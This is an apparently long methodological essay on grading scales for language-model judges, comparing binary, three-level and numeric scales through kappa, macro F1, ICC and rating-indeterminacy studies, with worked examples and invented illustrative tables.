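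Quadratic-weighted kappa tends to favor longer scales. Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, showed that it should rise with the number of categories under a broad range of conditions, while the linear version is less sensitive. Suppose two graders' underlying judgments of quality follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.80. If both grade yes or no, with the threshold at the median, they agree on 80% of answers and kappa is 0.59. On a very fine scale, they would almost never choose exactly the same number, but quadratic-weighted kappa would be close to 0.80. The finer scale therefore lowers raw agreement and raises kappa, even though the graders' underlying judgments are the same.

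Kappa is also hard to interpret when one level dominates, which can easily happen when levels are collapsed. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran their judge on university chemistry answers with yes-or-no criteria. On one criterion, the judge matched the human grader in 93.1% of cases but kappa was exactly 0, because nearly every student had met the criterion and a judge could do as well by always answering "met". Graded scales have the same problem if raters use only part of the range. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts the reasoning from court decisions, both annotators gave almost every item a 4 or 5 on most quality ratings. Kappa is unstable in such cases and can even be negative. On the two ratings that did vary, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.48 and 0.74. A very low kappa may therefore mean that a criterion is too easy to meet to be a good test of the judge.

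### The evidence that partial credit lowers agreement

The most direct evidence against a middle level comes from Sharma and colleagues, who published their benchmark of research reports in November 2025. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. Three research agents, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, answered every prompt, for a total of 303 responses. Nine expert annotators supplied the reference verdicts, and three language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) acted as judges. The table shows the macro F1 between judges and experts.

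| Agent that wrote the reports | Scale | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Binary | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.724 |
| Google | Binary | 0.732 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| OpenAI | Binary | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.721 |
| Perplexity | Ternary | 0.538 | 0.528 | 0.559 |
| Google | Ternary | 0.553 | 0.532 | 0.567 |
| OpenAI | Ternary | 0.546 | 0.527 | 0.557 |

Agreement is higher on the binary scale in all nine comparisons, by an average of 18.5 points. The agents rank in the same order on both scales. OpenAI's agent (0.664 ternary, 0.597 binary) is just behind Google's. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

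Every judge in this comparison graded on three levels, and the binary figures come from strictly collapsing those verdicts to two levels afterwards. Both sets of figures therefore describe the same verdicts.

The invented table shows how much macro F1 can rise from this step alone:

| Statistic | Three levels | Strict collapsing | Lenient collapsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 68% | 82% | 82% |
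| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Under strict collapsing, macro F1 rises by 20 points, about as much as in the benchmark, although no grader has changed a verdict. The F1 for "met" stays at 0.82, because merging the other two levels doesn't affect which answers either grader called "met". The gain comes entirely from replacing the 0.36 for "partial" and the 0.69 for "not met" with a single 0.82 for the merged level. The same must be true of the benchmark, where judges and experts agree equally well on both scales about which criteria an answer fully satisfies.

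By contrast, quadratic-weighted kappa is higher with three levels (0.70) than after strict collapsing to two (0.64). A developer who preferred partial credit could cite kappa with as much justification.

A ternary macro F1 of about 0.55 is poor agreement, given that guessing would score about 0.33, and it is a concern for anyone who relies on individual three-level verdicts from these judges. But comparing this with the binary results can't show that a judge would agree better with experts if it had only two options.

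The claim about discriminative power is based on the ranking of three agents, which can be ordered in only six ways, and one agent was far behind the other two. Google's agent leads Perplexity's by 0.111 on the ternary scale and by 0.128 on the binary one, so collapsing to two levels slightly widens the gap. Whether that makes the agents easier to tell apart depends on how much each scale's scores vary from prompt to prompt. A middle level could also help separate individual reports without changing the order of the agents' averages.

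*AuthTrace* (2026), which tests how well systems assemble evidence from a single author's writings, reports a similar result on a four-level scale. One annotator rescored 200 answers from 0 to 3, and most disagreements with the judge were between 1 and 2, the two partial-credit levels. The paper calls the distinction between correct and incorrect more robust, at 82% agreement. Merging levels cannot lower raw agreement, so some of that robustness may come from the merging itself. The disagreements didn't favor any particular system, so the graded scores could still support comparisons between systems.

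#### Adding examples to the criteria

Sharma and colleagues also varied the wording of the criteria while keeping the scale fixed, so the number of levels can't distort that comparison. One version of each criterion included short examples in brackets, such as a relevant study or the name of a policy, and the other had none. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, examples raised macro F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points on the binary scale and by 2.5 to 3.6 points on the ternary one. (The paper's text describes the binary gain as larger, but its table shows the reverse.) Asking a language model to expand the criteria lowered macro F1 by 15 to 22 points, perhaps because the added detail changed what each criterion required.

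So three-level grading gained at least as much from clearer criteria as two-level grading did. That is some reason to think part of the disagreement over "partial" comes from vague criteria and would shrink with better wording, though the two gains differ only slightly.

### Comparisons between different criteria

Other comparisons of binary and graded verdicts use different criteria for each scale. One example is CHARM-100, the set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on which Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash was often one level off. It has four ordinal criteria, one binary criterion (factual accuracy), and one criterion about length whose options have no order.

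| Criterion | Exact agreement | Within one level | Kappa | Exact agreement after merging to two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy (binary) | 87% | – | 0.64 | 87% |
| Naturalness | 58% | 93% | 0.72 | 86% |
| Satisfaction | 42% | 85% | 0.65 | 76% |
| Specificity | 40% | 86% | 0.55 | 75% |
| Helpfulness | 38% | 85% | 0.63 | 78% |

The kappas for the four ordinal criteria are quadratically weighted. The last column is calculated from the published counts by merging the lower two levels into one and the upper two into another.

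Factual accuracy, the binary criterion, has by far the highest exact agreement of the five criteria but ranks third by kappa. Merging the four levels of the ordinal criteria into two raises their exact agreement from 38–58% to 75–86%, which removes most of the gap and brings naturalness within a percentage point of factual accuracy. The reference labels are also much more skewed toward one verdict for factual accuracy than for the other criteria. A judge that always answered "met" would have been right 72% of the time on factual accuracy, whereas one that always chose the most common level of naturalness would have been right only 36% of the time.

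Agreement within one level needs the same caution. Given how often each level of satisfaction occurs in the labels and in the judge's verdicts, about 55% of pairs would fall within one level by chance. On a three-level scale, only confusing "met" with "not met" counts as a miss, so the judge in the invented table would score 96%, against 72% by chance. On a two-level scale, every judge would score 100%, because no verdict can be more than one level off.

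The judge did not use the third of the four levels, "somewhat satisfied", for any of the 28 conversations with that label, and put 27 of them at "very satisfied". Each of those 27 counts as within one level, so near misses like these don't show that the judge can use all four levels.

Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking types of scale from these results. Factual accuracy was the only binary criterion, so nobody can tell whether the judge did well on it because the scale had two levels or because accuracy was easier to judge in these conversations. The kappas for the two types of scale are also weighted differently. They recommend a binary scale where there is a defensible threshold and an ordinal one where the gradations are meaningful.

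The reference labels are also somewhat uncertain. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, and a second round of annotation covered only 50 conversations. Agreement between the two rounds was highest on naturalness, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.87, and was 0.62 on factual accuracy. Some of the judge's apparent errors on factual accuracy may therefore come from disputable labels, for instance where one annotator treated an omission as a factual error and the other didn't.

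Comparing different datasets makes the problem worse. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the binary verdicts concern chemistry answers and health chatbot replies, while the graded ones concern learners' essays, dialogues and general assistant replies. A difference in agreement between the two groups could come from the subject, the raters or the scale. The graded human labels also depend on a rounding rule, because they are averages of the raters' levels with halves rounded up. For 46.8% of the essays in one set, the average falls exactly halfway between two levels, so rounding down would have changed which verdict counts as an exact match.

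Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, report figures that, if compared directly, would support the opposite conclusion to that of Sharma and colleagues. They had five current models judge news summaries on a five-point scale and HealthBench medical replies on a binary one. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of judges), was 0.58 for the summaries and 0.38 for the binary criteria. But the two scales were applied to different kinds of text, and the alpha for the five-point scale counts near misses as partial agreement, which is impossible with only two levels.

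Even two binary figures may not be comparable. Sharma and colleagues note that their binary macro F1 exceeds the 0.709 that HealthBench reported, but the two benchmarks use different experts, criteria and answers, and only HealthBench's judges had two options from the start. On HealthBench, Han and Kim's newer judges reached only 0.62 to 0.69 by majority vote, depending on the wording of the rubric and the instructions.

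### Designing a fair comparison

To find out whether a middle option helps, a tester has to ask the judge about each criterion separately on each scale. Only the options and their descriptions should change, and each verdict should come from a fresh call so that the judge can't repeat or adjust its earlier one.

Collapsing is no substitute for two-level grading, because it assumes that a judge without a middle option would have called every answer it graded "partial" "not met". The judge in the invented table gave 20 "partial" verdicts, and with only two options it might change some of them to "met". If it changed only the 6 that the human considers fully met, raw agreement with the strictly collapsed human verdicts would be 88%. If it changed only the other 14, agreement would be 68%. Strict collapsing gives 82%, but two-level grading could give anything from 68% to 88%, and the three-level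 verdicts aren't enough to determine the figure.

Both scales must also cover the same answers and criteria, and abstentions can easily make the two sets differ. In CHARM-100, specificity has a "not applicable" option, and its agreement figures leave out the 19 conversations for which either the judge or the reference label used it. If a judge abstains more on one scale than on the other, the tester should compare only the answers that have a verdict on both and report how many were dropped.

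Han and Kim's experiment is a good model for the statistics, although it compares rubric wordings rather than grading scales. All five judges scored every item under all six versions of the rubric, and Han and Kim calculated each difference from items with scores under both versions. Before running the evaluation, they fixed their hypotheses and how large a difference in alpha would count as an effect. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole articles or conversations instead of single verdicts. Verdicts on the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Repeated runs also matter, because one of their judges, GPT-6 Luna, gave a different score in about a quarter of repeat comparisons on the news summaries.

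Comparing the two scales then requires a measure that doesn't depend on the number of levels. One candidate is how often the judge gives the higher score to whichever of two answers experts consider better. If ties count as half right, a judge that guesses will get 50% on any scale.

The invented table contains 3,168 pairs of answers to which the human gave different verdicts. The judge's three-level verdicts order 82% of them correctly. Strict collapsing lowers this to 78% and lenient collapsing to 74%, because merging creates ties between answers that the judge had mostly put in the right order. Some of those pairs involve an answer that the human called "partial", which gives the three-level scale an advantage. But if we keep only the pairs in which the human called one answer "met" and the other "not met", the result is still 92% for three levels and 88% after strict collapsing. Macro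 F1 had put strict collapsing 20 points ahead on the same verdicts. (A judge that had only two options from the start could do better or worse than the collapsed one.)

A real test of the two scales should use an expert ranking that relies on neither, such as one based on which of two complete answers experts prefer. Otherwise the scale that matches the form of the experts' labels will have an advantage. The ranking also has to cover many answers, because a ranking of three systems will usually be too coarse to reveal a difference between the scales.

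Agreement among judges can't substitute for comparing their scores with expert ratings. When Han and Kim rewrote the parts of the rubric their judges disagreed on most, alpha on the news summaries rose by 0.069, but the rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' ratings changed by −0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. A grading scale could likewise make judges more consistent with each other without bringing their ranking of answers closer to the experts'.

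## What a verdict of "partially met" can mean

A judge and an expert can both mark a criterion "partially met" for unrelated reasons. The judge may have noticed that half of the required content is missing, while the expert found all of it but wasn't sure what the criterion required. Both verdicts become 0.5 in the score, and every agreement statistic will count them as a match.

### Five causes of a middle verdict

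A judge can mark the side-effects criterion from the drug rubric, "names two side effects and says when to call a doctor", as "partially met" for at least five reasons.

| Cause | A reply that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion is missing | Names nausea and dizziness but gives no advice about a doctor |
| The content is present but weak | Names nausea and dizziness and adds "get help if things get bad" |
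| The criterion's wording is vague | Names nausea and vomiting and tells the patient to phone the pharmacist if they last more than two days |
| The judge is unsure | Names hair loss and ringing in the ears and tells the patient to call a doctor if either appears; the judge can't recall whether this drug causes them or one with a similar name |
| There is too little evidence to decide | Refers the patient to an attached leaflet for both points; the judge receives only the text of the reply |

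Two of the causes, a missing part and weak content, are shortcomings of the reply, and fixing them would benefit a patient. The other three are unrelated to the reply's quality.

The reply about nausea and vomiting is clear and useful, but whether those count as two side effects, and whether a pharmacist will do instead of a doctor, depends on what the rubric's author meant. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop abstract, calls a task *vague* if it relies on a poorly defined concept and *ambiguous* if it gives too little context to work out what its author meant. The question of how many side effects the reply names is vague. The question about "doctor" is closer to ambiguous, since a sentence on why the patient should call would probably settle whether a pharmacist will do.

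When the judge is unsure about hair loss, half credit is wrong whatever the truth is. If this drug causes both symptoms, the reply fully meets the criterion, and if the other drug causes them, the whole warning is useless. The 0.5 is the judge's probability that the reply is right. A judge who knew the drug could give the correct verdict from the same text, but even an expert would need to see the leaflet.

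A developer who finds that a fifth of all verdicts are "partial" therefore can't tell what to fix. Training the model further might help if its replies leave things out, but it won't help if the criterion is unclear or the judge doesn't know enough pharmacology.

### How a binary scale handles the same replies

All five causes remain when the middle option is removed. HealthBench's all-or-nothing rule for compound criteria settles the first case, but it doesn't define how specific the advice about seeing a doctor must be, so one judge may accept "get help if things get bad" and another may not. Each judge rounds borderline replies up or down by its own rule, which isn't in the rubric.

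Suppose 60 of 100 replies clearly meet a criterion, 20 clearly don't, and 20 are borderline. A judge that counts every borderline reply as meeting the criterion will report that 80% meet it, and one that counts them all as failing will report 60%. Both judges would repeat every verdict if asked again, so a repeatability test would not reveal a problem with either. They would agree with each other on 80% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.55.

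Rao and Callison-Burch got similar figures from ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 yes-or-no criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash graded reports by three research agents and agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. OpenAI's agent scored 0.62 with Claude as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about enumeration or depth. These figures don't separate disagreements over borderline content from plain errors, but they show that judges can disagree often on a binary scale.

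Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on borderline content in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a model to write research plans, then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's on 100 research goals. Each goal had ten rubric items, and three experts checked whether each plan satisfied them. The experts marked 73.8% of items as satisfied in the untrained model's plans and 79.8% in the trained model's. Goel and colleagues describe the experts as generally lenient, because they passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.

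Three language models judged the same items much more strictly than the experts did. The table compares each model with the experts' majority vote. Each cell gives the figure for the untrained model's plans first, then the figure for the trained model's.

| Judge | Experts passed the item: judge agreed | Experts failed the item: judge agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% / 34.1% | 97.7% / 96.2% | 0.16 / 0.13 |
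| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4% / 45.5% | 90.7% / 89.2% | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 22.1% / 29.3% | 97.7% / 95.0% | 0.10 / 0.10 |

Together with the published overall agreement, these rates imply that, for every judge, the experts passed and the judge failed roughly 95% or more of the disputed items. Goel and colleagues think the likely reason is that judges and experts treat partial fulfilment differently. The pattern would fit experts rounding partial fulfilment up to a pass and judges rounding it down to a fail.

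The judges' instructions probably also contributed. For each item, a judge had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as having a well-justified rationale or avoiding unnecessary cost, and list any it violated. The item counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. A plan could therefore contain everything the item asked for and still fail it because the reasoning was poorly justified. Neither the experts nor the judges had a middle option, so the data can't distinguish disagreement over partial fulfilment from general strictness.

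The improvement from training looks similar under both standards. On the full test set of 685 goals, GPT-5 marked 18.1% of items as satisfied before training and 23.2% after, a gain of 5 points, while the experts' figures on their 100 goals rose by 6. The absolute scores, however, differ by more than 50 points between the two standards. A developer deciding whether a plan is ready to use needs the absolute score, which depends mostly on how the grader treats imperfect fulfilment.

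### The case for making annotators decide

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products, argue for binary verdicts. Willison (2024) summarised Husain's advice against 1-to-5 scales. Husain recommended that a domain expert instead answer yes or no to whether the AI had achieved the desired outcome, and write a critique that explains each answer and captures the nuance a yes or no leaves out.

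Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, collected their recommendations in a guide. According to its current edition, *AI Evals*, annotators often pick middle values to avoid hard decisions, and a binary choice stops them from "hiding uncertainty in middle values". The guide also argues that annotators draw the line between a 3 and a 4 inconsistently, and that yes-or-no decisions are faster. (Its claim that graded scales need larger samples is wrong for most comparisons, as the earlier calculations show.)

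This is a good argument against a middle option with no stated meaning. If an annotator can choose "3" for an incomplete reply, an unclear criterion or a difficult case they met when tired, nobody can tell afterwards which reason applied. The argument is weaker against a middle level with a written description, because the annotator then has to decide whether the description fits. The guide presents its advice as opinion about what works in most cases, not as a universal rule.

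The advice also assumes that one person sets the standard. Husain and Shankar recommend giving a single domain expert the final say on quality. If that expert rounds borderline replies up, then rounding up is the standard for the product, and other people and the LLM judge can learn it from the expert's written critiques. A benchmark with dozens of annotators has no single expert to set the standard. If each annotator is forced to decide, the labels will look clean but follow many different rounding rules.

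### Items with more than one correct rating

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases that a single label can hide, where one rater considers more than one rating correct depending on how they read the instructions. The paper calls this *rating indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater has one answer and the answers conflict.

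They compare two ways of collecting ratings. Under *forced choice*, the rater picks one option. Under *response-set* rating, the rater picks every option that could reasonably apply, so a yes-or-no question has three possible results: yes, no, or both. The share of raters who choose "yes" under forced choice is then

$$P(\text{yes})=\theta_{\text{yes}}+f\,\theta_{\text{both}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ is the share who consider only "yes" reasonable, $\theta_{\text{both}}$ is the share who consider both answers reasonable, and $f$ is the fraction of the second group who pick "yes" when they have to choose. The tester observes only the left side.

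Suppose 100 raters must each label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and 60 choose "toxic". In one case, those 60 consider only "toxic" reasonable and the other 40 consider only "not toxic" reasonable. In another, 45 accept only "toxic", 25 accept only "not toxic", and 30 accept both and split evenly between them. The labels divide 60 to 40 in both cases, but the share of raters who accept "toxic" is 60% in the first and 75% in the second. A website that removes comments when at least 70% of raters accept "toxic" should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

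Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice data can identify the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that the instructions cover every case in which several ratings seem right. One way to do this is to add a "Maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

#### The experiment

To find out whether this matters in practice, they took 11 existing rating tasks, on qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, and used eight commercial language models as judges. Each model rated every item ten times under forced choice and ten times with response sets. From these ratings, they estimated how often a model that answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". In the second toxicity example, that figure is 15 out of 40, or 0.375. For the fluency of summaries, it ranged from about 0.10 to 0.53 across models, so two models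 could give the same forced answers and still differ a lot in which answers they included in their response sets.

The researchers then ranked the judges by various agreement statistics and checked how well the top-ranked judge decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how common a property is. On the toxicity task, forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight, but Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than Mistral Small's. In the published version, which has nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected by their own method.

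For each option, that method finds the difference between the share of human response sets that include it and the share of the judge's response sets that include it. It then averages the squared differences. The method worked almost as well when only 100 items had both kinds of rating and the researchers estimated the rest.

However, the human response sets in the experiment are hypothetical. The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed various rates at which people who said "no" would also have accepted "yes", using the range they had measured in the models. The 31% is also the largest loss they found. At low rates of indeterminacy, up to about 0.2 or 0.3, the best forced-choice statistic did nearly as well as their method, although simple agreement and kappa were already worse. Most of the tasks involve one broad quality per item, whereas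 rubric criteria tend to be narrower and may leave less room for several correct verdicts.

Both sides of this argument object to a middle option that means whatever the rater wants. They disagree about whether a borderline item has a right answer that a careful person could find. There is one for the drug with the similar name, so "Maybe" would only excuse the judge from looking it up. The nausea and vomiting item has no right answer, at least until somebody rewrites the criterion. A "Maybe" of this kind shouldn't automatically earn half credit. Guerdan and colleagues want the person who uses the ratings to decide how to treat it, so a content moderator could count every "Maybe" as toxic while a researcher counts none.

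### A remedy for each cause

#### Splitting a compound criterion

If judges keep choosing "partial" because part of the content is missing, the rubric's author can split the criterion into smaller ones. *AI Evals* recommends this for tracking gradual progress, for instance by checking five expected facts separately instead of rating accuracy from 1 to 5.

The author then has to divide the weight, which is an advantage because anyone reading the rubric can see how much credit partial fulfilment earns. The side-effects criterion has a weight of 3. If naming the side effects gets 1 point and the advice about a doctor gets 2, the reply that only names them earns a third of the credit instead of the customary half, and its score on the whole rubric falls from 0.65 to 0.60.

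Some criteria should not be split, because their parts are useless alone. A dose of "5" is useless if the reply doesn't say whether it means milligrams or tablets, but splitting the criterion into number and unit would give that reply half credit.

#### Describing the levels

When a criterion is partially met because the content is weak, it is harder to split, since "clear" is not a separate part of the advice. The rubric writer can keep a middle level and describe it. For example, full credit might require naming a symptom or a length of time after which to call a doctor, and partial credit might go to advice that says to get help but not when.

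Judges seem to need more help with weak reasoning and flaws than with missing parts. Among Goel and colleagues' three judges, kappa was 0.57 to 0.63 on whether the plan handled everything in the rubric item, but only 0.20 to 0.35 on whether it had a well-justified rationale or overlooked flaws. Adding a description to the rubric won't necessarily close that gap. Sharma and colleagues found that longer criteria written by a language model lowered agreement with experts, so the rubric's author should test new descriptions on a sample of answers before relying on them.

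#### Rewording the criterion

For the pharmacist reply, the author could write "names two distinct side effects (nausea and vomiting count as one) and says when to call a doctor or pharmacist". But it is hard to know in advance which phrases will cause trouble. *AI Evals* advises against writing a detailed rubric before reading any outputs, partly because people's idea of a good answer changes as they read, which it calls "criteria drift". In its example, a support agent correctly passes refund requests to a human, but a reviewer might realise how frustrating the process is for customers only after reading several conversations.

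A practical approach is to have two people grade a sample, discuss the items they disagree on, and rewrite the criterion to cover them. If the concept is hard to define, as "toxic" is, response-set ratings at least record the problem, but they take raters more effort.

#### Collecting several verdicts

A majority vote can correct the error of an unsure judge. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 84% of the time. But judges built on the same model will share many knowledge gaps, and voting won't help if all five confuse the same two drugs. Giving the judge the drug's official leaflet would cost less than running five judges and would fix the cause of the error.

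If three of five judges say "met", the average is 0.6. When the question has a factual answer, that average is only a rough indication of how likely the reply is to be right. The tester should not read it as 60% fulfilment, but should record the majority verdict and keep the split as a sign of doubt.

#### Allowing "cannot assess"

A judge needs a way to abstain when it doesn't have the evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework includes a "cannot assess" verdict, with four settings for scoring it: skip, zero, partial and fail. Skipping removes the criterion from the calculation, including its weight in the denominator.

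Suppose the judge can't see the leaflet and abstains on the side-effects criterion. The table shows the effect on two replies, one that meets only the dose criterion (weight 5) and one that meets only the criterion about other medicines (weight 2).

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Only the dose criterion met | Only the other-medicines criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Half credit | 0.65 | 0.35 |
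| No credit | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Skipping a criterion gives it the average score of all the others, so it helps a reply that does well elsewhere more than one that doesn't. For criteria that describe faults, skipping and scoring zero both mean no penalty, because the denominator excludes negative weights. A tester who wants to assume the worst has to apply the full penalty.

The fair treatment depends on why the evidence is missing. If the patient received the leaflet but the testing software dropped it, the gap isn't a fault in the reply, and skipping the criterion is reasonable. If the reply mentions a leaflet that doesn't exist, the patient got no warning, and the verdict should be "not met".

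A judge can also use "cannot assess" to avoid deciding. Its instructions should therefore limit that verdict to cases where the evidence lies outside the material it received, and require it to fail a reply that simply omits the side effects. Testers should publish how often each judge abstains, because a judge that skips its hardest cases will look more accurate than one that attempts them all.

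## How language models use five-point, ten-point and hundred-point scales

A longer scale is only an advantage if the judge spreads its scores across the levels. A judge that gives nearly every reply 4 out of 5 is using little more than one of its five levels. Two judges can also rank the same replies identically but give them very different scores, so a tester has to check the ranking and the scores separately.

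### Correlation and absolute agreement

Suppose an expert gives five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a judge gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their Pearson correlation is 1, because a constant shift doesn't affect it. Compressing the scores evenly doesn't affect it either, so a judge that gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 also has a correlation of 1 with the expert. Both judges would pick the same best reply as the expert, but if the pass mark is 4 points, each passes one reply while the expert passes two.

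The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) for absolute agreement penalises both faults. It treats the score that rater $j$ gives to answer $i$ as a sum:

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far answer $i$ lies above or below it, $\beta_j$ is how generous rater $j$ is, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. The ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from the answers. With $n$ answers and $k$ raters, the estimate for a single rater is

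$$\text{ICC}=\frac{A}{A+R+E},\qquad A=\frac{MS_I-MS_E}{k},\quad R=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{n},\quad E=MS_E$$

where $MS_I$, $MS_R$ and $MS_E$ are the mean squares for answers, raters and leftover error in an analysis of variance. $A$, $R$ and $E$ estimate how much variance comes from the answers, the raters and everything else. For the judge who is always one point low, they are 2.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives an ICC of 0.83. The compressed judge also gets 0.83.

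The ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If the expert's scores ran only from 2 to 4 in half-point steps and the judge was again one point low, the ICC would fall to 0.56. A low ICC can therefore mean that the judge is inaccurate or that the answers are similar in quality.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges' scores with workers' own ratings and finds both compression and shifts. The judges' average scores varied over a narrower range than the workers' did, and the level they centered on differed a lot between judges. A Llama judge gave almost everything the same score.

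### The same items on three scales

In January 2026, Li and colleagues used the ICC to test whether the numeric range of a scale affects agreement between people and language models. They drew on six benchmarks:

- STS-B (how similar two sentences are)
- ToxiGen (how toxic a text is)
- MoralChoice (decisions in ethical dilemmas)
- TruthfulQA (whether short answers are true)
- MT-Bench (answers to open-ended requests)
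- SummEval (news summaries)

The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B, all without extended reasoning. Each judge scored 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items, 25 per benchmark, on the same three scales. They waited about a week or more between scales so they wouldn't remember their earlier scores.

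| Scale | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the model panel | Agreement between the panels' averages | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The first three columns of figures are ICCs. Li and colleagues conclude that people and models agree best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10. However, agreement is only 0.013 higher on 0–5 than on 0–100, and the tables have no confidence intervals.

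The drop in agreement between human raters and models is larger on 0–10, but some of it seems to come from the human raters. Most of the drop is due to the six male students. Their reliability fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The six female raters were equally reliable on both scales, and their agreement with the models fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other two scales, so the drop is hard to attribute to them.

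The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the human panel ranged from 0.596 for Mistral to 0.816 for GPT-4o, while changing the scale shifted any single judge's agreement by at most 0.07. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered Llama's agreement on the 0–10 scale from 0.753 to 0.694, about as much as a change of scale. Still, 0–5 was the best scale or within 0.01 of the best in all eight combinations of judge and temperature tested.

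#### Differences between benchmarks

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale has the highest intraclass correlation (ICC) on four benchmarks, the 0–100 scale on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale on MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, several of these rankings could easily change in a new sample.

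MT-Bench has some of the lowest ICCs in the table but also the smallest gaps between people and models, at 8% to 9% of the range. ToxiGen has much higher ICCs but larger gaps, at 13% to 15%. The MT-Bench answers were probably of similar quality, which lowers the ICC, as in the example with half-point steps. Pooling all six benchmarks raises the ICC, because the mixture of toxic texts, paraphrases and summaries varies much more than any one of them. The pooled ICC of 0.853 therefore overstates the agreement a tester would get on one task.

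Li and colleagues also compared each judge's own scores across the three scales. On sentence similarity, the ICC was 0.939 for Mistral and 0.955 for Llama. On MT-Bench, it fell to 0.479 for Mistral and 0.868 for Llama, and the average over all six judges was 0.740. Some of this inconsistency may be random, since the judges ran at a fairly high temperature. The study did not repeat runs on the same scale, which would have shown how much scores vary by chance.

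#### What the study varied

Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a reply worth 7 out of 10 could get 3.5 out of 5. The MT-Bench prompt allowed one decimal place, which makes 51 possible scores between 0 and 5. The study therefore tested the numeric range while keeping the number of levels practically unlimited. It had no binary or ternary condition, so it offers no evidence on whether a rubric should allow partial credit.

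### Favourite numbers and unused levels

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 numeric ranges, from 0–1 to 0–1000, without changing the rest of the prompt. GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded the answers. With all scores rescaled to 100 points, 14.2% of those on the other ranges differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on 0–5. Changing from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 5% of scores by more than 10 points on a set of mathematics problems and 20% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. Across all ranges, shifts of this size were more common on tasks that call for judgment (19.9%) than on tasks with checkable answers (11.8%).

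The judge's preference for certain numbers caused the most extreme shifts. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a score of 7.0 58.5% of the time, although the maximum was 7.2. After rescaling, 7.0 becomes only 80 out of 100, so many excellent answers lost a fifth of their marks. On a range of 1.3 to 2.04, the scores barely moved because the judge often gave 2.0, which is almost the maximum. Few people would use such ranges in a rubric, but the experiment shows that the judge's scores partly reflected familiar numbers instead of positions on the scale.

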